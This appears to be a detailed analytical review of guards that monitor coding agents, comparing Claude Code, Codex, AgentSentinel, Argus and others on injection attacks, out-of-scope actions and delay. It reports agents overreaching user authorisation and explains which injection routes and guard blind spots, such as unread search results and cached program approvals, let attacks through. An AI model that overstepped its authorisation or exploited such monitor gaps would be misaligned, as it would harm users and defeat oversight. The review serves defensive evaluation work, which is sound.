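| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

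The second stage can only release calls that the first stage has flagged. It released most of the harmless ones and roughly one in nine of the real harmful ones.

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses among 52 actions. If the 52 actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

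Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier. The classifier sometimes treated one earlier approval of a similar action as general permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Such actions are hard to judge because the agent is working on the user's problem. The synthetic attempts to leak data, which the classifier missed a third as often, conflict more clearly with the user's request.

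These results also come from an older version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than the current default, Sonnet 5. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the changes also help against attacks Apollo had not shared.

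### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox. In the standard setting, commands can read files, but they can write only in approved directories and cannot use the network. Auto-review comes in only when the agent wants to cross that boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this happens when:

- a command asks to run outside the sandbox
- the sandbox blocks a network request
- the agent wants to edit a file outside the approved directories
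- an outside tool needs approval because of its description or settings
- the agent's browser is about to open a new website

Requests to operate a desktop application still go to the user.

With this arrangement, the network block would stop a test from secretly uploading a file, however harmless the command looked. The agent could then ask to run the whole test command outside the sandbox. The reviewer would have to answer the same question as Claude Code's classifier, but with more information.

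The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's choice. If the agent found "job abc123" through a search, the reviewer can check the search result, but it may also read any instructions an attacker has planted there. In tests by people and by other models, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving a command.

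The reviewer weighs how risky the action is against how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, says that even a high-risk action can pass if the user has given enough authorisation. The company also uses network rules that always allow certain sites, always block others, and require approval only for unfamiliar ones.

After the reviewer refuses an action, Codex passes the reason to the main agent and tells it not to use a workaround to get the same result. The agent has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. If the reviewer takes too long, the action does not run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. This permission is much narrower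 than what some of the runtimes tested by Kodathala and colleagues gave. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which may refuse again if the policy forbids the action outright.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

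In a test to estimate false blocks, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. Users approve almost everything, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

In OpenAI's tests for misses, which used synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions and 99.3% of those in which an injection was meant to run an attacker's code or send data out. Including injections that delete or tamper with data lowers the second figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review's verdict. They don't report how many cases each test contained.

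Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, while OpenAI's were synthetic. OpenAI's figures also cover only actions that reach the reviewer, and in both products a harmful edit inside the working directory is not sent to a reviewer. These figures therefore don't establish that Auto-review misses 10% of overreaching actions and auto mode 17%.

### Compared with a person answering prompts

Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people actually review them.

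Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Given the same commands, auto mode refused 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

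The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

A test environment may exaggerate people's carelessness. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer connected to a company's live database has a better reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue. I expect developers working on their own projects to do better than 13.6%, but reaching 89% would take much closer attention.

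The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that has a list of dangerous actions. Auto mode missed 11% of them and 17% of the real actions that had gone too far. Anthropic has not published how well people catch the subtler real ones, or how many harmless commands the testers refused.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they do push back on some things. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

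Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

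These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode were flagged, so the comparison could look different across all sessions. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would imply about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems.

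The results are good evidence that auto mode stops more of the blatantly dangerous commands than a user who approves prompts without reading them. They provide little evidence about how it compares with a user who reads each prompt, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Both products against the same injections

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on the versions available on 17 July 2026. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

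| Agent | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded.*

Claude Code clearly did better, but almost entirely because of the models. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The comparison provides more evidence about OpenAI's guard, which was associated with about 70% fewer successful attacks.

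Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the models. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same simple browser tools and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. This setup may have affected Codex in particular, because Auto-review examines calls to outside tools only when their description or settings require approval. Auto-review may therefore not have checked some of the harmful browser actions.

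If anything, the test should have put Claude at a disadvantage, because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and attacks often transfer best between related models. But the results for Codex may already be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

Both agents look much worse in a newer test, which neither company ran. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, with no attacker involved. For each task, an answer key defined which objects the agent could change, and any action on another object counted as out of scope.

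Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's checker approved 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's classifier also blocked 19 of 52 legitimate actions, Codex's reviewer blocked 12 of 116, and Qwen Code's checker blocked 15 of 49. Codex's reviewer blocked a slightly smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues could not show statistically that any of the three checkers distinguished out-of-scope actions from legitimate ones.

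However, the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A checker had no way to infer these rules. It could only detect that the request didn't specify whether the action was allowed, and block it until the user clarified, which is roughly what Anthropic prompts its classifier to do.

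Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted limits, such as the owner and the environment, and had the products judge the same recorded actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
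| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened if the checker had only become stricter or more lenient. The figures for the original requests differ from those in the live runs because the checkers' verdicts sometimes change between runs. Across three rounds, Claude Code's classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's reviewer did no better with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code's misses dropped to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

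Yang and colleagues also tested how withholding tool results affects the checker. They ran nine models through a common procedure modelled on Qwen Code's checker, which, like Claude Code's, does not read tool results. A command to cancel a job often contains only a number, and the job's owner appears only in an earlier search result. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they could read the tool results. None of these tests put planted instructions in the checker's input, so they don't measure how well Anthropic's choice to withhold tool results protects against such instructions.

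Codex's remaining misses occurred because its reviewer approved some actions despite rating them as poorly authorised. In one round with the limits stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

All three agents had the same tasks in the live runs, so the complete products can be roughly compared. Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of the 128 tasks, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54. Much of this difference arose before any check, because Codex's agent, running GPT-5.5, proposed far more out-of-scope actions than Claude Code's, running Claude Sonnet 5.5.

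Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. The added sentences were complete because they came from the answer key. Users writing their own would sometimes forget a limit, and Yang and colleagues did not test how the agents or their checkers perform when one is missing.

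## How many harmful operations do these guards stop?

AgentSentinel and Argus each present a guard and a set of attacks built to test it. AgentSentinel reports that its guard let harm through in 4% to 15% of runs, and Argus reports that its guard halved the number of successful attacks. These figures don't show which guard is better, because the papers used different attacks and models and defined a successful defence differently.

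### AgentSentinel on BadComputerUse

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, BadComputerUse, has 60 scenarios, each of which adds an attack to a different task. In some, the user's request contains an extra malicious command. In others, a mock web, SSH or database server returns planted instructions, or the task could lead the model to install a Python package that doesn't exist. They also hid triggers in the agent's system prompt, put backdoors into common programs, and wrote tasks in which the user asks the agent to damage its own supporting services. The last ten scenarios come from AgentDojo, whose simulated bank, email and travel applications Hu and colleagues rebuilt as working web services.

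They ran the scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without a guard, 87% of the attacks succeeded on average. Nearly all the attacks that failed were among the ten from AgentDojo, and no more than five of those succeeded against any one model. Half of the ten failed against GPT-4-Turbo because it could not complete the underlying task.

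AgentSentinel's defence success rate averaged 79.6% across four models: 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo, 66.7% with GPT-4o, 93.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model acted as both agent and auditor. A run counts as defended if the guard refuses every harmful operation and blocks no harmless ones, except where the agent can work around the refusal. Runs in which the guard stopped the attack but also ruined the task count as failures, so the share of attacks stopped may be higher than 79.6%.

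Finding that share requires separating misses from false blocks, but the paper uses the terms for them inconsistently. The reversed use of "false positive" mentioned earlier comes from its table of definitions, where the term means accepting a harmful operation and "false negative" means refusing a harmless one. When discussing the results, Hu and colleagues use both terms in the ordinary way, giving refused software installations as examples of false positives and attacks that got past the auditor as examples of false negatives.

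The data fit the discussion better than they fit the table's definitions. One of the defences compared with AgentSentinel only wraps the user's task in markers and tells the model to pay attention to the text inside them. It cannot refuse an operation, yet under the table's definitions its "false negative" rate of 81.2% and "false positive" rate of zero would mean that it refused harmless work in most tasks and never missed an attack. Under the ordinary meanings of those terms, it missed most attacks, as one would expect.

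On this reading, the published percentages give the following counts for the 240 runs (60 scenarios with four models):

| Outcome | AgentSentinel | AgentSentinel without system traces |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 191 | 70 |
| Miss | 10 | 135 |
| False block | 26 | 23 |
| Attack failed for another reason | 13 | 12 |

AgentSentinel missed between one and four attacks with each model. The wide gap in defence success between the Claude and GPT models comes mostly from false blocks, 25 of the 26 of which occurred with the GPT models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o both missed the same attack, which hides commands from the shell's history.

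Harm may have occurred in more than ten runs. When a guard made both kinds of error in one run, Hu and colleagues classified the run by its first refusal. If that refusal blocked a harmless operation, they counted the run as a false block, even though the guard also let a harmful operation through. Harm therefore occurred in at least 10 and at most 36 of the 240 runs, which gives the range of 4% to 15%.

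Their definition of a defended run also depends on the guard's decision rather than on what happened to the machine. If AgentSentinel killed a process just after the process had deleted a file, the run would apparently still count as defended.

### What the system traces add

The right-hand column of the table is the best evidence for tracing system calls. Hu and colleagues removed the tracing from AgentSentinel, so that the auditor judged each tool call from the task context alone. Average defence success fell from 79.6% to 29.2%. Misses rose from 10 to 135, while false blocks hardly changed. (One published miss rate for the version without traces makes its row add up to 105%, so it is probably a misprint. The count of 135 fits the published average.)

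The agent, the model and the scenarios stayed the same, so a better auditing model cannot explain the difference. But removing the traces takes away both the auditor's evidence about what a command actually did and most of its chances to intervene. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full system consulted the language model 2.8 times per tool call, about three times as often as the version without traces. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of the evidence and the extra checks. Hu and colleagues did not test a version that audited every sensitive operation but withheld the process chain, which would have shown how much the evidence alone is worth.

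The size of the effect also depends on the mix of attacks. A guard that reads only tool calls will almost never detect a backdoored copy of `ls`, but it can recognise an injected command to upload a key. Hu and colleagues found that the version without traces did better against prompt injections than against attacks on the agent's own services or against tasks that exploit made-up names, so a benchmark with more plain injections would have made the traces look less important.

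Joos and Pradel ran a second comparison with different attacks and a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They took 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or opening a remote connection for an attacker, and delivered each by four routes while the agent worked on a real software bug. They judged each of the 340 attacks by its effect on the machine or on the attacker's server. The table shows the share that succeeded. Drift reads only tool calls and their results, while AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer, which is Joos and Pradel's own guard, follow what the tools do on the machine.

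| Route of the attack | No guard | Drift | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injected into the task description | 97.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 12.9% |
| Tool with a hidden harmful function | 100% | 100% | 50.6% | 7.1% |
| Planted script that the task description says to run | 100% | 100% | 25.9% | 15.3% |
| Harmful code that runs with the project's tests | 100% | 100% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
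| All | 99.4% | 83.5% | 33.8% | 10.6% |

Drift stopped about two thirds of the injected commands, whose harm was visible in the tool call, but none of the attacks that came by other routes. It even included running the planted script in the plan it enforced. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' result, although access to system events is not the only difference between Drift and AgentSentinel.

A low attack success rate can also mislead when reported alone. Joos and Pradel tested a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, that checks each tool call. Only 11.5% of attacks succeeded against it, almost as few as against AgentBouncer. But it refused so many harmless tool calls that the agent often never reached the attack. In runs without an attack, the agent solved about 1% of its tasks.

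AgentSentinel did much worse here than in its developers' test. It let 115 of the 340 attacks succeed, and the late stops described earlier account for only 24 of those. Even if all 24 stops had come in time, 27% of the attacks would still have succeeded. Missing evidence caused more of the failures than late stops did. For example, the auditor never received the full web address of some connections. The hidden tools and poisoned tests are also harder than much of BadComputerUse.

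Most of the 36 attacks that beat AgentBouncer were steps that aren't clearly malicious on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing with it. Five of 20 attempts to write malicious code into `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a shell starts, also succeeded. AgentBouncer's auditor receives the name of the file but not the text the program is writing to it. No attacks succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories. When Joos and Pradel used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and auditor, the overall attack success rate fell to 7.6%.

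### Argus on ORBIT

Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT because most existing benchmarks simulate an agent's tools as Python functions, so a guard in the kernel has nothing to observe. ORBIT runs a small agent that acts through real shell commands. Its 126 attack scenarios fall into nine suites. Eight suites pair each of five user tasks with three attacks, and the ninth has six scenarios. Another 43 scenarios contain the same user tasks without an attack.

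Each successful attack leaves a specific trace, such as a particular file or network event. After each run, the test software checks for that trace and ignores Argus's reports, so an attack that Argus detects too late still counts as successful. Kashyap and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for scoring attacks by the defence's own alerts.

Each scenario ran five times with each model, and an attack counted as successful if it worked even once. This is a harsh standard, because an attack with a 20% chance of working in any one run has a 67% chance of working at least once in five. The results are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve than to the risk from a single encounter with a planted instruction.

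Defence success on ORBIT is the share of attacks that failed, including those the model refused without help from Argus. The published rates are 61.1% for GPT-5.1, 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 63.1% for GLM-5.2.

The 61.1% defence success rate for GPT-5.1 under Argus needs correcting because it covers all 126 scenarios, while most of the overall figures cover only 111. Adding up the published results by suite shows that those figures leave out the suite whose attacks try to disable the monitor. With GPT-5.1 under Argus, 49 attacks succeeded, none of them in that suite. The published attack success rate of 38.9% is 49 out of 126. Out of 111, the rate is 44.1%, which makes defence success 55.9%.

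The same 111 scenarios give these totals for all four models:

| Model | Successful attacks without a guard | Successful attacks with Argus | Defence success with Argus | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 49 | 55.9% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 31 | 72.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 41 | 63.1% | 35% |
| All | 242 | 121 | 72.7% | 50% |

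The correction hardly changes the average, which Kashyap and colleagues report as 74.1%. It matters more for their comparison of Argus with other defences, because they ran it only on GPT-5.1.

### Argus against CaMeL

Two of the other defences in that comparison only add instructions to the prompt. They reached 2.7% and 3.6% defence success, which is within chance variation of the unguarded agent's 2.7%. DataSentinel, a classifier that screens documents before the agent reads them, reached 22.2%. The defence closest to Argus was CaMeL, which makes the agent write a structured plan and tracks where the data in each tool call came from. Kashyap and colleagues report 54.8% for CaMeL and 61.1% for Argus.

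On the full set of 126 scenarios, Argus defended 77 (61.1%) and CaMeL 69 (54.8%). Argus's 55.9% is out of 111 scenarios, so comparing it with CaMeL's 54.8% doesn't show a tie. CaMeL's figure matches no whole number of scenarios out of 111.

Argus defended eight more scenarios than CaMeL, but that lead could come entirely from the suite aimed at the monitor. Argus defended all 15 scenarios in that suite and 62 of the other 111. Kashyap and colleagues don't report CaMeL's result for that suite. If CaMeL defended seven of the 15, the two defences are level on the other 111 scenarios, and if it defended fewer, CaMeL is ahead there. The suite is also a poor test of CaMeL, because the attacks look for a monitoring process that CaMeL doesn't have.

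The published results don't show whether Argus or CaMeL stops more prompt injections. A lead of eight scenarios in 126 would be weak evidence anyway, especially as the scenarios share a few user tasks. Argus has a much clearer advantage in task completion, with the agent completing 98% of its tasks under Argus and 77% under CaMeL.

### Why some attacks are easier to stop

Argus's success varied far more by attack type than by model. The next table adds up the four models' results. Each type has 60 attacks in total, except the last, which has 24.

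| Type of attack | Successful without a guard | Successful with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation that tells the agent to run a command | 16 | 1 |
| Instructions in build logs to leak diagnostic data | 44 | 4 |
| Instructions in a runbook (a guide to routine operations) to disclose credentials | 18 | 5 |
| Instructions in a local file | 47 | 28 |
| Instructions in a web page | 43 | 29 |
| Instructions in search results to send information elsewhere | 45 | 31 |
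| Instructions in the user's own task | 18 | 14 |
| Attacks on Argus's permission rules | 11 | 9 |

Argus cut successful attacks from 78 to 10 in the first three rows, but only from 135 to 88 in the next three.

Kashyap and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the attack stands out in the system calls. A planted command starts an unexpected program or contacts an unexpected host, which Argus can often recognise with simple checks of names and paths. For example, an agent reading build logs seldom has a reason to send anything to a host it has never used. Argus does not hold new processes, so it presumably caught most of the planted commands one step later, when they tried to write outside the working directory or open a connection.

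When the user asks the agent to look something up, it has to send queries and open connections anyway. An injected instruction can therefore leak information by changing what the agent sends or where it sends it, without changing the kinds of system calls it makes. If the information goes to a host that the user named, Argus allows it without an audit. If it goes to an unfamiliar host, the auditor can hardly tell whether the site is an attacker's or a legitimate one that the agent has just found, because it never receives the search results. The same difficulty applies to web pages, and to local files when the task involves reading them.

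This weakness matters because web pages and search results are where a stranger can most easily plant text. An attacker needs more access to alter a company's runbook or build logs.

The row for commands is weaker evidence for Argus than it appears, because only GPT-5.1 was very vulnerable to these attacks without it. Argus stopped all 15 attacks on that model. Both Claude models refused every attack unaided, and one attack succeeded against GLM-5.2 with or without Argus. The build-log results are stronger evidence, because three models were vulnerable there. With Argus, successful attacks fell from 15 to none for GPT-5.1, from 15 to one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 12 to three for GLM-5.2.

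Both teams also tested attacks on the guard itself. AgentSentinel withstood 17 of 20. No attack disabled Argus, but attacks on its permission rules succeeded almost as often as they did without Argus.

### What the guard adds to the model's own refusals

Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% defence success under Argus, the best result in the test. But only 9 of the 111 attacks (8.1%) had succeeded against it without a guard, so Argus added only about eight percentage points.

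For this reason, the reduction in successful attacks is a better measure of the guard than defence success is. It compares attack success with and without the guard:

reduction = 1 − (attack success with the guard ÷ attack success without it)

By this measure, Argus did better with GPT-5.1 (55%) than with GLM-5.2 (35%), although defence success was lower with GPT-5.1. With Opus 4.7 the reduction was 100%, but nine attacks are too few to show that Argus works better with that model. Those attacks came from only four of the eight suites, and none came from the search or web suites, where Argus did poorly with the other models.

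AgentSentinel's results also credit the guard for some attacks that failed without it. With no guard, 53 of the 60 attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Hu and colleagues count 58 as defended by AgentSentinel. At least five of those 58 had therefore failed against the model alone.

Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use both with and without safeguards, from tests that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An early set of safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. For the three other models tested, the improved safeguards cut successful attacks by 80% to 86%. Readers could not tell from the final rates alone, which lie between 1.4% and 2.4%, how little the early safeguards helped or how much the improved ones did.

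How many attacks a guard can prevent depends heavily on the model, since halving GPT-5.1's 97% attack success rate on ORBIT prevents far more attacks than halving a rate of 2%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also had high attack success rates, up to 92%. In the same test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. Later models have improved on this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

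However, a more resistant model helps only if it can detect some sign of the attack. In Joos and Pradel's tests, the hidden tools and the poisoned project tests gave GPT-5.6 Luna nothing suspicious to refuse, and all 170 of those attacks succeeded without a guard. AgentSentinel reduced the number of successes to 79, and AgentBouncer reduced it to 12.

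## How long does the check delay the agent?

A guard slows the agent in three ways. Monitoring adds a little time to each event. Holding an operation adds the time it takes to pause it, query the auditor and act on the result. If the auditor uses a language model, the agent also waits for the model's output. The first two delays usually last milliseconds. A model takes from a few tenths of a second to several seconds, so the total delay depends mainly on how often the guard calls the model.

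### Watching and holding

Monitoring from inside the kernel adds little delay. ActPlane caused a slowdown of at most 8.4%. Argus avoids nearly all of this overhead for other programs, because each of its kernel programs first checks whether the current process belongs to the agent and does nothing more if it doesn't.

Holding a connection also adds little delay. In Gopalakrishna's tests, the median delay was 4.3 milliseconds, and 95% of holds added no more than 6.8 milliseconds. Applying the rules took 0.024 milliseconds of the median. Identifying the process behind the connection, one exchange with the verifier and two digital signatures took the rest.

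Rule-based checks on tool calls take about as long. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present their tool Aegis, which scans the arguments of each tool call for signs of risk, applies a set of policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks finished within 23.1 milliseconds. These times include the exchange with Aegis's server but presumably not the wait for a person to answer a referral. A rule-based guard in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) took a median of 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated runs, and the rules themselves accounted for more than half of that time.

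Aegis would delay an agent that makes a hundred tool calls by less than a second in total. A guard that checks lower-level operations causes small delays far more often. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks what leaves it. The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request, which they call negligible next to the time the agent's model takes. That is true for a single operation, but a build that performs 10,000 file operations in the shared working directory, one after another, would take about 19 seconds longer.

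### Waiting for a model

Several 2026 papers time guards that consult a language model:

- *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed two guard models on 277 steps by an agent running on GPT-5.5, which itself needed 3.75 seconds per step. One was the paper's own model, which gives a reason with its verdict. The other was Llama Guard 3, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe".
- *StepGuard* (2026) timed a model trained to check each tool call, using tasks from AgentDojo.
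- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) ran a mid-sized open model on its own hardware to judge the calls that simpler checks could not settle.
- *Parallax* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the network, as the last of three tiers.
- *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested TRIAD, a guard that sends its objections back to the agent and then checks the revised plan.

| Measured in | What the time covers | Delay |
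|---|---|---|
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Llama Guard 3, verdict only | 0.15 s per step |
| *StepGuard* | Specially trained model | 0.60 s per tool call |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Open model on local hardware | 1.2 s per query |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | The paper's own model, verdict and reason | 1.57 s per step |
| *Parallax* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.09 s per query (median) |
| *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | Guard plus any replanning by the agent | 5.10 s per step |

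The hardware and tasks differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. Much of the large gap between the two models in *SAFETY SENTRY* comes from output length, since Llama Guard generates 3 tokens on average and the other model 78. TRIAD's figure is high partly because it includes the time taken after an objection. In the worst case, the agent revised its plan several times and the step took an extra 24 seconds.

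How much the delay matters depends on the agent's speed. The guard in *StepGuard* took 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time, while the slower one in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 42% to the time each of the agent's steps took.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because different kinds of guard ran on the same simulated robot tasks. A guard that only matched rules added almost no delay. Guards that made one call to a specially trained model per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and those that relied on a general model for key steps added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. The paper classifies the slowest guard, RoboSafe, as rule-based, but RoboSafe has a language model reason about every small movement before the robot makes it.

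### AgentSentinel's counts and an estimate of its delay

All of these guards check an agent's steps or tool calls, whereas AgentSentinel can hold many operations within a single call. Hu and colleagues counted them while running their 60 scenarios with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made 525 tool calls, which led to 4,990 held events, or between nine and ten per call:

| What settled the event | Events | Share |
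|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2,811 | 56% |
| Cache of earlier approvals | 684 | 14% |
| Language model | 1,495 | 30% |

Hu and colleagues counted 1,495 model queries, which is about 2.8 per tool call. Their discussion of limitations gives the figure as 2.4 without explaining the difference. They don't report a delay in seconds, because varying network speeds made their timings unreliable.

The measurements from other guards allow a rough estimate. With 2.8 queries per tool call and about 25 per task, the delay would be as follows:

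| Time per query | Delay per tool call | Delay per task | Queries before the time budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s (open model in *Agent-Sentry*) | 3.4 s | 30 s | 91 |
| 2.1 s (Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Parallax*) | 6.0 s | 52 s | 52 |
| 3.0 s (assumed for a larger model) | 8.5 s | 75 s | 36 |

The last column refers to AgentSentinel's limit of 110 seconds of auditing per process.

The middle row is the best guess for a guard built today with a small commercial model. At that speed, checking a typical tool call would take longer than GPT-5.5 took to complete a step in the tests above. Without the rules and the cache, all 4,990 events would have gone to the model, adding about 20 seconds per tool call and nearly three minutes per task.

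The estimate could be too low because it leaves out the model call that updates the task summary. That call can happen once per tool call and, at 2.1 seconds each, could add as much as 18 seconds per task. The estimate could also be too high, because delays overlap when two processes wait at the same time. The scenarios were short, averaging fewer than nine tool calls, whereas a long coding session can have hundreds.

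### What the cache saves and what it risks

The cache stores the path and kind of access for each file that AgentSentinel's model has approved. AgentSentinel therefore queries the model only once when an agent keeps reopening the same log file during an analysis.

The cache settled only 14% of held events, but it also removed 84% of the file events and 61% of the network events from the remaining queries. Shorter queries cost less and are probably answered faster.

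The drawback is that a mistaken approval granted for every task stays in force when the task changes. Approvals of programs look especially risky. AgentSentinel keeps a separate list of safe executables and, as Hu and colleagues describe it, lets any program on the list start. If the model has approved the Python interpreter for every task, the guard would later let Python start with any script. It could still hold the script when the script opened an unapproved file or connected to an unapproved host.

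Argus remembers more specific verdicts. Each one applies to a particular kind of operation, right and target, and depends on whether the process has had access to sensitive data. If the auditor approves a connection to a host and the process later reads a credential, the next connection needs a new verdict.

### When time runs out

The agent's software times out if a tool takes too long to finish, which limits how long a process can be held. Hu and colleagues set AgentSentinel's limit at 110 seconds, about 90% of the time the agent waits for a tool. After that, AgentSentinel lets the process continue and only logs what it does.

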